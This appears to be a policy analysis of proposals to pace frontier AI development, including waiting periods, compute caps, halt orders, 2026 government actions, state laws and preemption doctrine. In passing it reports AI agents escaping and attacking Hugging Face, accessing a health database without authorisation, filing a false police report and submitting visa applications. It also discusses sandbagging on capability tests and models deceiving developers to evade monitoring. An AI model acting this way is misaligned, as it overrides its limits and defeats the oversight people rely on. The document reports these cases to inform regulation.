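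The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers rules that take effect only when needed. It would set thresholds for when automated AI research looks likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources elsewhere, such as to new applications. This approach would not slow development if the danger never appeared, but the thresholds have to be crossed early enough for the government to act in time.

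A safety duty triggered by a capability score could begin only shortly before AI overtakes top human experts. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, sets its trigger on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. A rise of five points used to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the trigger of 205 would be about two years away. But the post also cites an estimate that AI would dominate the top human experts at about 210, which at the same pace would come less than four months after the duty began. The author concedes that this proposal is much weaker than other plans, and defends it as a commitment that companies might actually make.

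In the long run, Lifland and colleagues prefer a risk ceiling, which would let a company go faster when it had strong evidence of safety. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would average their estimates. The ceiling would also give a company credit for choosing a slower but safer design, which a computation cap would not do.

Their example of a ceiling is a risk of disaster of about 1% per company per month. With three companies, the chance of at least one disaster would reach 40% in about 17 months. They call this an enormous risk and compare it with the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. But in their example, going at full speed would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, so even this ceiling would be an improvement. They offer these figures only as illustrations because they are highly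 uncertain about the real ones, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate either risk. An administration that disliked a company could also pressure the assessors, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that the assessment was biased. A uniform cap on computation leaves officials much less room to target a company this way.

### Emergency halts and an outright ban

An emergency halt order can apply to any step of development, but it would normally cover one company. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the first order could last 45 days. If it stopped all of a company's work on new models, and time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, the company's time horizon would end up about 25% shorter than without the order. Competitors would keep working, so if the runner-up were one month behind the halted company, the frontier as a whole would be delayed by about a month and then advance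 at the runner-up's pace.

Fear of halt orders might slow development more than the orders themselves. A company that expected an order after a serious accident would have good reason to contain its models better and train them more slowly. But officials could not routinely use halt orders to slow development, because they would first have to find an immediate danger in a particular model.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause and the list of precursors would have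 the immediate effect. A ban on superintelligence alone might change nothing for years, since every company could say its models had not reached that level.

Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend almost entirely on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. A ban on only research with no person involved would let companies continue much as they do now, while a ban on all AI help with AI research would be one of the strictest measures in this debate. If AI help accounts for 40% of progress, as in the rough calculation from METR's figures, removing it would cut growth from 10-fold to 4-fold a year, about as much as a 75-day wait during which all progress stopped.

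Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Leicht suggests that an enforced speed limit would in practice ban runaway self-improvement. That seems a better way to write the law, because a regulator would not have to decide whether particular research was "recursive".

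### What a regulator would count

Companies could get around a waiting period even if inspectors checked the date when training ended and the date when researchers first used the model. Companies save versions of a model throughout training, and researchers could use one of these before the official end. A company could also improve its model in many small steps, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. To prevent this, the law could compare each version with the best model that had already completed its wait, so that small improvements would count together.

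Inspectors would also have to recognise AI research. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to do so by examining how a model was being used. They would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A rule that covered only a developer's internal use would leave another gap. Anthropic could release a model on the day it finished training, and OpenAI's researchers could use it as paying customers while Anthropic's own staff waited. The two companies could help each other avoid the delay in this way without any agreement. The rule could close this gap by covering AI research by any frontier developer, with any company's model.

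Computation is easier to measure than progress, but measuring it still requires a lot of bookkeeping. Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job on its chips, including who started it, which model it used and how many chip-hours it took. The company would convert different kinds of chip into a common unit, separate capabilities work from everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. Larsen and Dean define capabilities work broadly, so research that improves both safety and capabilities counts entirely as capabilities work.

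A company could satisfy such a measure without slowing down by labeling capabilities experiments as safety research or renting computation that its logs did not include. It could also answer customers' questions and then train on the answers, which is why Larsen and Dean count that computation separately. Some of this could happen without anyone lying. When a project could fit either category, managers who are short of computation will tend to choose the label that lets it continue.

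In the full web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that their basic method would not withstand this pressure, but they think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap. That error would weaken the cap but still hold research to about a third of the 64% in their example.

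Leicht calls input limits fairly easy to game, but a harder problem is that a company can obey a computation cap and still speed up by finding algorithms that need less computation. The cap itself gives researchers a stronger reason to look for them, because it makes computation scarce. Regulators would therefore need to monitor AI capabilities as well and tighten the cap if progress did not slow.

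Companies can also distort capability tests by sandbagging, which means training a model to do badly on the official tests of AI research while it remains excellent at the research itself. Lifland and colleagues suggest giving the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and having AI auditors search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. They would also keep some tests private. These measures don't help if the tests are too easy for the best models, a problem METR has already had in measuring time horizons.

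Congress should therefore combine a waiting period, a computation cap and capability tests rather than rely on one measure. A company that split its progress into small steps to escape the waiting period would still have to obey the computation cap. If it learned to do more with less computation, its researchers would still have to wait for the newest model. The capability tests could then be fairly rough, since regulators would mainly need them to notice when the other two limits had stopped working.

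## Whether those powers would work in practice

No American government has enforced a waiting period or a cap on research computation, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is too new to provide much evidence. But the Trump administration restricted two companies' models in 2026 with powers it already had, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training. Those episodes are the best available evidence of how a federal law would work.

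| What happened in 2026 | Who acted, and on what authority | How long | Effect on release | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme for early government access, 2 June | Trump, by executive order; companies join voluntarily | Up to 30 days per model | Possible delay | None |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, under export-control law | 12 June to 1 July | Both models went offline for all customers | Slight, through foreign staff |
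| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June to 8 July | Delayed the broad launch | None reported |
| White House Accord and its deadlines | Six companies, by voluntary pledge | First deadlines on 31 December | None so far | None so far |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI, by its own decision | Two weeks | None reported | Stopped some reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI, by its own decision | 20 September to 1 October | None reported | Stopped training of its most capable models |

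### Government action on releases

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets a developer give the government up to 30 days' access to an advanced model before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking would not be covered, even though it could speed up development considerably.

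Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On the evening of 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality that fast, so it switched both models off for every customer. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5.

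Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It is doubtful that either ground fits. A person abroad who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats it as unsettled whether the company has exported anything. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. Members of the House also questioned it in a June letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). Anthropic complied and Commerce backed down within three weeks, which left the legal question open.

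Outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the order either. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Commerce's letter gave no specifics. As Anthropic understood it, someone had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said other public models could do the same. Commerce either recalled a very widely used product over a minor weakness or, if Anthropic is wrong, had found something that thousands of hours of safety testing had missed.

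The order did little to slow development. Anthropic's American employees could keep using both models for research, but its foreign employees could not, only because export law treats them like customers abroad. This restriction may have held up some teams for a couple of weeks.

OpenAI delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had asked for this. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing supports this, since the Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the limited release, which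 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news".

The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Without a published framework, a developer planning a release has to guess what officials will accept and may give up more than a written rule would require.

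### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

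The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, but they did not explain what would happen to a company that reported late, and they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

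In early December the task force agreed on dates with the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline on 31 December and then train its next two models before the auditor reported anything.

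### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's own decisions delayed development more than anything the government did in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). It began a broader pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

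The September pause lasted eleven days, about a tenth of METR's 3.6-month doubling time. Even if the pause had stopped all progress, it would have made the time horizon of OpenAI's models only about 7% shorter on any later date. The real loss was probably smaller, because researchers could analyse old results and plan new experiments during the pause.

The pause is more useful as evidence that a company can stop and restart frontier training. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A government halt order would therefore be practical, at least at OpenAI, if officials knew when to give one.

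But OpenAI decided for itself what justified a pause and when to resume, and none of its competitors had to stop. According to Parekh, the company disclosed the September pause around the end of November, two months after it ended. In an essay published at the same time, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they proposed no enforcement and no role for government. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so voluntary pauses are likely to stay short, as these two did.

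### What a statute would add

Authority over work inside the companies is the most valuable power Congress could add for influencing the pace of development. Export law concerns what reaches foreigners, so it gives Commerce very little power over a training run in Texas that only Americans work on. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system in June without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one. Judges have also become less willing to stretch old statutes. They stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, and they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance.

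Lifland and colleagues think the government could already require companies to pace development with almost no further preparation. OpenAI's pause suggests that they are right about the engineering, but it doesn't show whether such a requirement would be legal. A company with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to challenge it in court.

Statutes also last longer than executive actions, because repealing a statute takes both chambers of Congress and, usually, the president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the controls on Anthropic with a letter, and Trump had earlier repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI. An order's terms can also change a great deal before the president signs it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the June order with a draft that the White House rejected in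 May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14.

That protects a power from repeal but doesn't make anyone use it. A later CAISI director who disliked SAFE's limits on capability growth could set none. This is a real weakness under a president whose statements about AI risk changed several times in one autumn. Congress could write a minimum waiting period into the law and let the agency lengthen it. An official who wanted no slowdown would then have to persuade Congress to change the law.

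Due process is the clearest gap in the present system. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the action against Anthropic and that none had to. Trump's order on early access gives companies no rights they can enforce. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

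Procedural safeguards would also make a licensing law more likely to survive a court challenge. If judges treated a model's output as protected speech, they would expect a licensing system to have clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to the courts. The Center for American Progress would also require disclosure of any restriction and possibly let Congress override one. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, Congress could override a restriction only by passing a new law, which the president could veto.

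Funding is less certain under any of these arrangements. Trump made his order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies have to carry it out with whatever money Congress gives them for other purposes. A statute can authorise a budget for CAISI, but Congress still has to fund it in yearly spending bills. Drug regulation is a more reliable model, because fees from drug companies fund much of the government's review of new medicines. Frontier developers could pay for testing in the same way, and they could easily afford the fees.

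### An 18-month start

Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait for most of SAFE's measures the bill's biggest problem. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold during that wait, from one working day to more than six weeks of full-time work.

The delay before SAFE's duties begin runs from the day the bill becomes law, so if the president signed it on 1 July 2027, they would begin on 1 January 2029. On the same trend, time horizons would grow about 120-fold between early December 2026 and that start date. This figure is rough, since METR's tasks are already barely adequate for measuring today's models and the trend may change. But even if doubling slowed to once every six months, time horizons would grow eightfold between the signing and the start of the duties.

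The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators, write standards and take comments on them, and hurried standards could be useless or easy to challenge in court. But that is no reason for companies to wait 18 months to begin their own tasks. The accord gives them about three months from signing to hire an auditor, and OpenAI had described its new halting system and internal reviews by November, less than two months after its September pause ended.

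Congress could therefore phase in the duties. Companies could begin reporting their internal models and giving evaluators access within 90 days, and the formal standards could follow. A waiting period could also start early, because officials would need to know only when training ended and when researchers first used the model.

### Models that stay inside the company

Each restriction the government imposed in 2026 concerned people outside the company, apart from the accidental effect on Anthropic's foreign staff. But at least two of the incidents that alarmed people began with unreleased models, which a release rule would not have covered. The model that reached the internet in September was still a research model. Stan reports that the first case before the Super Intelligence Force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

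Release rules can even encourage companies to keep models to themselves. A company that expects a long dispute over approval may accept less revenue from customers for a while and use the model for its own research, which needs no official approval.

SAFE deals with part of this by requiring tests before internal deployment. Under its new rules, OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and a law could require its test at the same point. But the September incident happened before that point, so evaluators would need access during training to catch a similar one.

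Amodei's proposed power to block training runs would not require an imminent danger. Parekh calls it close to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay. SAFE might allow something similar. Hashim and colleagues quote one provision that would let CAISI set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and another that would let it demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It could do so only if it knew what research a company was doing.

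### Staff and access at CAISI

CAISI tests models today because companies let it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered CAISI models before release since 2024, and that many other leading developers have since done the same. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier have suggested that companies could share models with important new abilities a few weeks before release, without any new law. That could work well while everyone cooperates. But a company that found something alarming in its own model would have the strongest reason to stop cooperating, and CAISI could not compel it to continue.

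The institute also warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power. That warning is hard to dismiss after June, but the administration found a choke point in export law without Congress creating one.

Staffing could determine how much a testing law slowed development, whatever its drafters intended. Suppose six companies each produce one important new internal model a month, and a proper test takes five people three weeks. Testing all 72 models a year would take 1,080 person-weeks, or about 24 full-time testers. With only 12, CAISI would test three models a month while six arrived. After a year, 36 models would be waiting, and a new one would wait a year for its test. If companies had to wait for the result, the shortage would slow them far more than a 90-day waiting period, without making the tests any better. Letting them go ahead without it would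 avoid that delay, but most results would then come too late to be useful.

The choice of rule also affects the kind of staff the agency needs. In September Amodei suggested either limiting computation for capabilities research or blocking models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer. That rule creates the better incentive but is much harder to enforce. An auditor can count chip-hours from a log, but judging whether safeguards match a model's abilities takes experienced researchers, and the companies can pay them far more than the government does.

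CAISI also lacks the leading role. Trump's June order puts the NSA in charge of classified testing and of deciding which models the order covers. Commerce has only a consulting role, which BGR notes the White House added after the May draft. If Congress let Commerce block models but left the best evidence with the NSA, Lutnick or a successor would depend on another agency for the evidence to justify blocking a model. A statute should require the NSA to share its results and lend CAISI some of its testers.

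Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who work on site and see confidential records. Federal Reserve supervisors had that kind of access to Silicon Valley Bank and identified serious problems before it failed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time. Officials could also respond too late to AI evaluators' warnings unless the law sets deadlines for acting on them.

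### China and distillation

A federal law could keep a Chinese model off the American market, but it could not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from training one in China. Opponents of a slowdown argue that the United States would therefore give up its lead. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, similarly warned that the June restrictions risked slowing American innovation and helping Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad.

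The claim about sales is plausible. A business in Brazil that lost Fable 5 without warning has a good reason to keep a Chinese model ready, especially one it can download and run itself, which no American official can switch off. The claim about development needs more evidence, since the June restrictions were short and hardly affected research.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese developers train their models partly on answers from stronger American models, a method called distillation. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distill and less valuable algorithms to steal.

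There is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials have a motive to blame copying rather than admit that Chinese engineers are catching up by themselves, and people close to those engineers have a motive to credit them instead.

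A simple calculation shows how much the answer matters. Let L be the American lead in months at the present pace, r the pace of American development under the law as a fraction of the present pace, and d the share of Chinese progress that rises and falls with American progress. If both countries now advance equally fast, Chinese developers draw level after

T = L / ((1 − r)(1 − d))

months. The table assumes a six-month lead, a figure chosen for illustration.

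| Effect of the law on American development | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% slower | 40 months | 53 months | 80 months |
| 50% slower | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

A 75-day waiting period would slow progress by roughly 15% if 40% of progress depends on the newest model. On these assumptions, the United States would keep its lead for more than three years even if Chinese developers gained nothing from distillation. A law that halved the pace of progress could end that lead within one or two years, depending on how much Chinese developers gained from distillation.

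The sketch leaves out several things. A developer can't overtake a model just by copying its answers, so Chinese companies would need strong research of their own to move ahead. They could also keep distilling models that are already public, so a slowdown would take time to reach them. If the law made American researchers wait 75 days to use a new model but let customers have it at once, Chinese developers could start distilling it before the company's own staff could use it for research. A waiting period should therefore come with either strong measures to detect distillation or a delay in release.

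China's access to advanced chips also affects the American lead. Congress is looking into allegations that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers he had been unaware of any diversion. With fewer advanced chips, Chinese developers would run fewer experiments, so American companies could slow down for longer before losing their lead. Lifland and colleagues would use that time to turn domestic limits into an international agreement as early as possible. A modest waiting period could probably work for several years without such an agreement, but a cap strict enough to halve the pace of development would need one much sooner.

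## Whether stronger state laws would add to the slowdown or get in the way

SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in force. If Congress added a waiting period to such a law, frontier developers would answer to state officials as well as federal ones. California, New York and Illinois already have laws that apply to these companies. None of those laws requires developers to slow down, but a state could pass a stricter one, and a court would then have to decide how much of it the federal law allowed.

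### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic abilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. The company can change the framework at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. About every three months, it must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessments it has made of the risks from internal use.

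New York and Illinois copied most of this. The table compares SB 53 with the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
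| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | The same, with more detail | The same, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Filing needed to develop or run a frontier model in the state | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
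| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Legislators in California and New York considered tougher versions of their laws. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits from 2030. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Only Illinois kept an audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, but the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's models are safe enough.

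The duty to report incidents is narrow too. In all three states, a model's escape counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death, bodily injury, or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It can also count if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model could break into another company's network and steal its data without clearly meeting any of these tests.

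### Whether any of them limits pace

A developer can comply with all three laws without delaying a model. It has to publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the report can come out the same day. A large developer also may not develop a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a statement there. This resembles a licensing requirement, but neither statute gives officials grounds for refusing a complete statement, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

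The duty to follow one's own framework comes closest to limiting the pace of development. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, California could sue the company for breaking it. But Anthropic could also drop the wait and publish its reasons within a month. Making promises binding may even lead companies to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than choosing a voluntary safety plan and being honest about it.

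The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes. If following its framework would delay an important model by two weeks, the fine alone would not be a good reason to wait, though bad publicity or the prospect of a larger lawsuit might be.

### What compliance has cost and changed

There is little evidence that SB 53 has slowed any company. California's legislature noted in the statute that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so they had done much of the work before the law passed. The second and third state laws add little to that work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and calls them a de facto national standard. A developer can write one framework for all three and report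 every incident within 72 hours. The usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is therefore weak here, although the Illinois audit does add a cost. OpenAI and Anthropic still supported the Illinois bill, and the Daily Herald reports that only five state senators voted against it.

The best evidence on cost concerns a stricter duty that no state has imposed yet. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen cybersecurity. OpenAI had recently added similar safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

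SB 53 did not cause those delays, since OpenAI built the safeguards after its models had attacked Hugging Face. But the safeguards resemble what OpenAI now wants California to require, which suggests that a state rule on monitoring during training could slow a developer that had not yet done the work. The rule would slow OpenAI least. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a rule could protect established companies from newer competitors. That would affect the number of companies trying to reach the frontier more than the pace of development there. OpenAI also has a motive to stress how burdensome its safeguards were, because the figures make it look responsible, and it has not published enough for outsiders to check them.

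### Lawsuits under older state laws

California's strongest action against a frontier developer so far relies on laws that do not mention AI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, 2026). The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

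Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that the company had missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape. He also says OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while it experiments on them. Doing so has a legitimate purpose, because a tester cannot measure how well a model hacks if its safeguards stop it from trying. The dispute is about whether OpenAI's test environment was secure enough for such a model.

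Four advocacy groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, filed a broader suit the same month. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite further incidents, including an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

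An injunction could affect pace more than anything in SB 53. A judge could order OpenAI to stop testing its best hacking models until it had better isolation and monitoring, and a company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court. Both cases are in San Francisco's Superior Court, and no judge has yet decided whether to grant an injunction in either. Such suits can deter companies and correct bad practices, but they are too slow for an emergency. Bonta filed his about four months after the attack, and time horizons double in less than that.

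Two of the earlier proposals, GAAIA and the White House text, would preempt SB 53 but leave general state laws alone. Bonta could then keep suing under nuisance law, although OpenAI would surely argue that an order about how it tests unreleased models amounts to state regulation of AI development. Safety advocates negotiating a federal law should therefore care at least as much about these general laws as about SB 53.

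### What a state could add above a federal floor

A state could slow development by requiring a longer wait than Congress did, monitoring during training, or human review of experiments that AI agents propose. It could also do so by covering smaller developers, setting much larger fines, or letting injured people sue for violations, which New York and Illinois expressly declined to do. Each of these measures would have to be allowed under both the Constitution and the wording of the federal law.

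Disclosure rules raise First Amendment problems because they compel companies to speak. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reports that a district court refused to block the law while the case continues and that xAI appealed. A win for xAI could endanger parts of SB 53. A waiting period would be much safer from this argument because it doesn't compel speech, but it raises harder questions about interstate trade.

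The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long held that this also limits what states can do, even when Congress has passed no law on a subject. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. Courts can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

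*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the first of these limits narrower than the industry had hoped. The producers admitted that California treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that its ban on selling certain pork was still invalid because it controlled how people farmed in other states. All nine justices rejected a rule that broad because it would have struck down many ordinary state laws that change what companies do elsewhere.

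The producers lost 5–4, although five justices thought they had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. One of those five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against them because she did not think judges could weigh farmers' costs against the moral value of treating pigs better. Six justices said courts could still balance burdens against benefits in a suitable case. A frontier developer could therefore bring a stronger case than the result suggests, especially if a state rule delayed research worth billions of dollars. California would reply that it was protecting its own residents from cyberattacks and more serious harms, which is a more familiar kind of local benefit than animal welfare.

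Congress can remove this risk by authorising the state rules, but the Supreme Court requires the authorisation to be unmistakably clear. In *New England Power Company v. New Hampshire* (1982), the court held that a federal clause preserving state authority preserved only the powers states could already lawfully use. A savings clause that protects "stronger state laws" might fail in the same way. The statute should say that a state may require a longer wait even if doing so burdens interstate commerce.

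### Why a savings clause may not be enough

*Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the airbag case, shows the other weakness of savings clauses. Under federal law, meeting a federal safety standard did not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. The court still ruled 5–4 for Honda, even though that provision seemed to favour the injured driver, Alexis Geier.

Federal officials had deliberately phased in airbags and automatic seat belts, starting with a tenth of new cars, and wanted manufacturers to try a mix of devices. They feared that forcing one device on everyone would cause a public backlash. The majority concluded that a local duty to fit airbags in all new cars would have defeated that plan. The savings clause kept Geier's claim outside the statute's express preemption clause but did not protect it from ordinary conflict preemption.

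The court limited this reasoning in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Federal rules let carmakers choose between two kinds of belt for some rear seats, and a family sued because Mazda had fitted the weaker kind. The court let this suit proceed because officials had allowed the weaker belt only out of doubt that the better one was worth its cost, and had no particular wish to preserve the choice. The court reasoned that if such doubt were enough for preemption, almost every federal safety standard would become a maximum.

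A developer's chances would therefore depend on how Congress and CAISI had described the 75-day wait in the record. The case would look like *Williamson* if they had described the wait as the minimum that safety required, and like *Geier* if they had described it as the longest possible without endangering America's lead over China. Members who want states to go further should be careful about praising 75 days as a perfect balance, even if that helps to win votes.

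### Cars and nuclear power

The Clean Air Act works as a floor for factories and power stations, as Alvarez says, but it bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. California is the exception because it regulated cars before the federal government did. The Environmental Protection Agency must grant California a waiver unless it finds one of a few specified faults in the state's request. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two standards.

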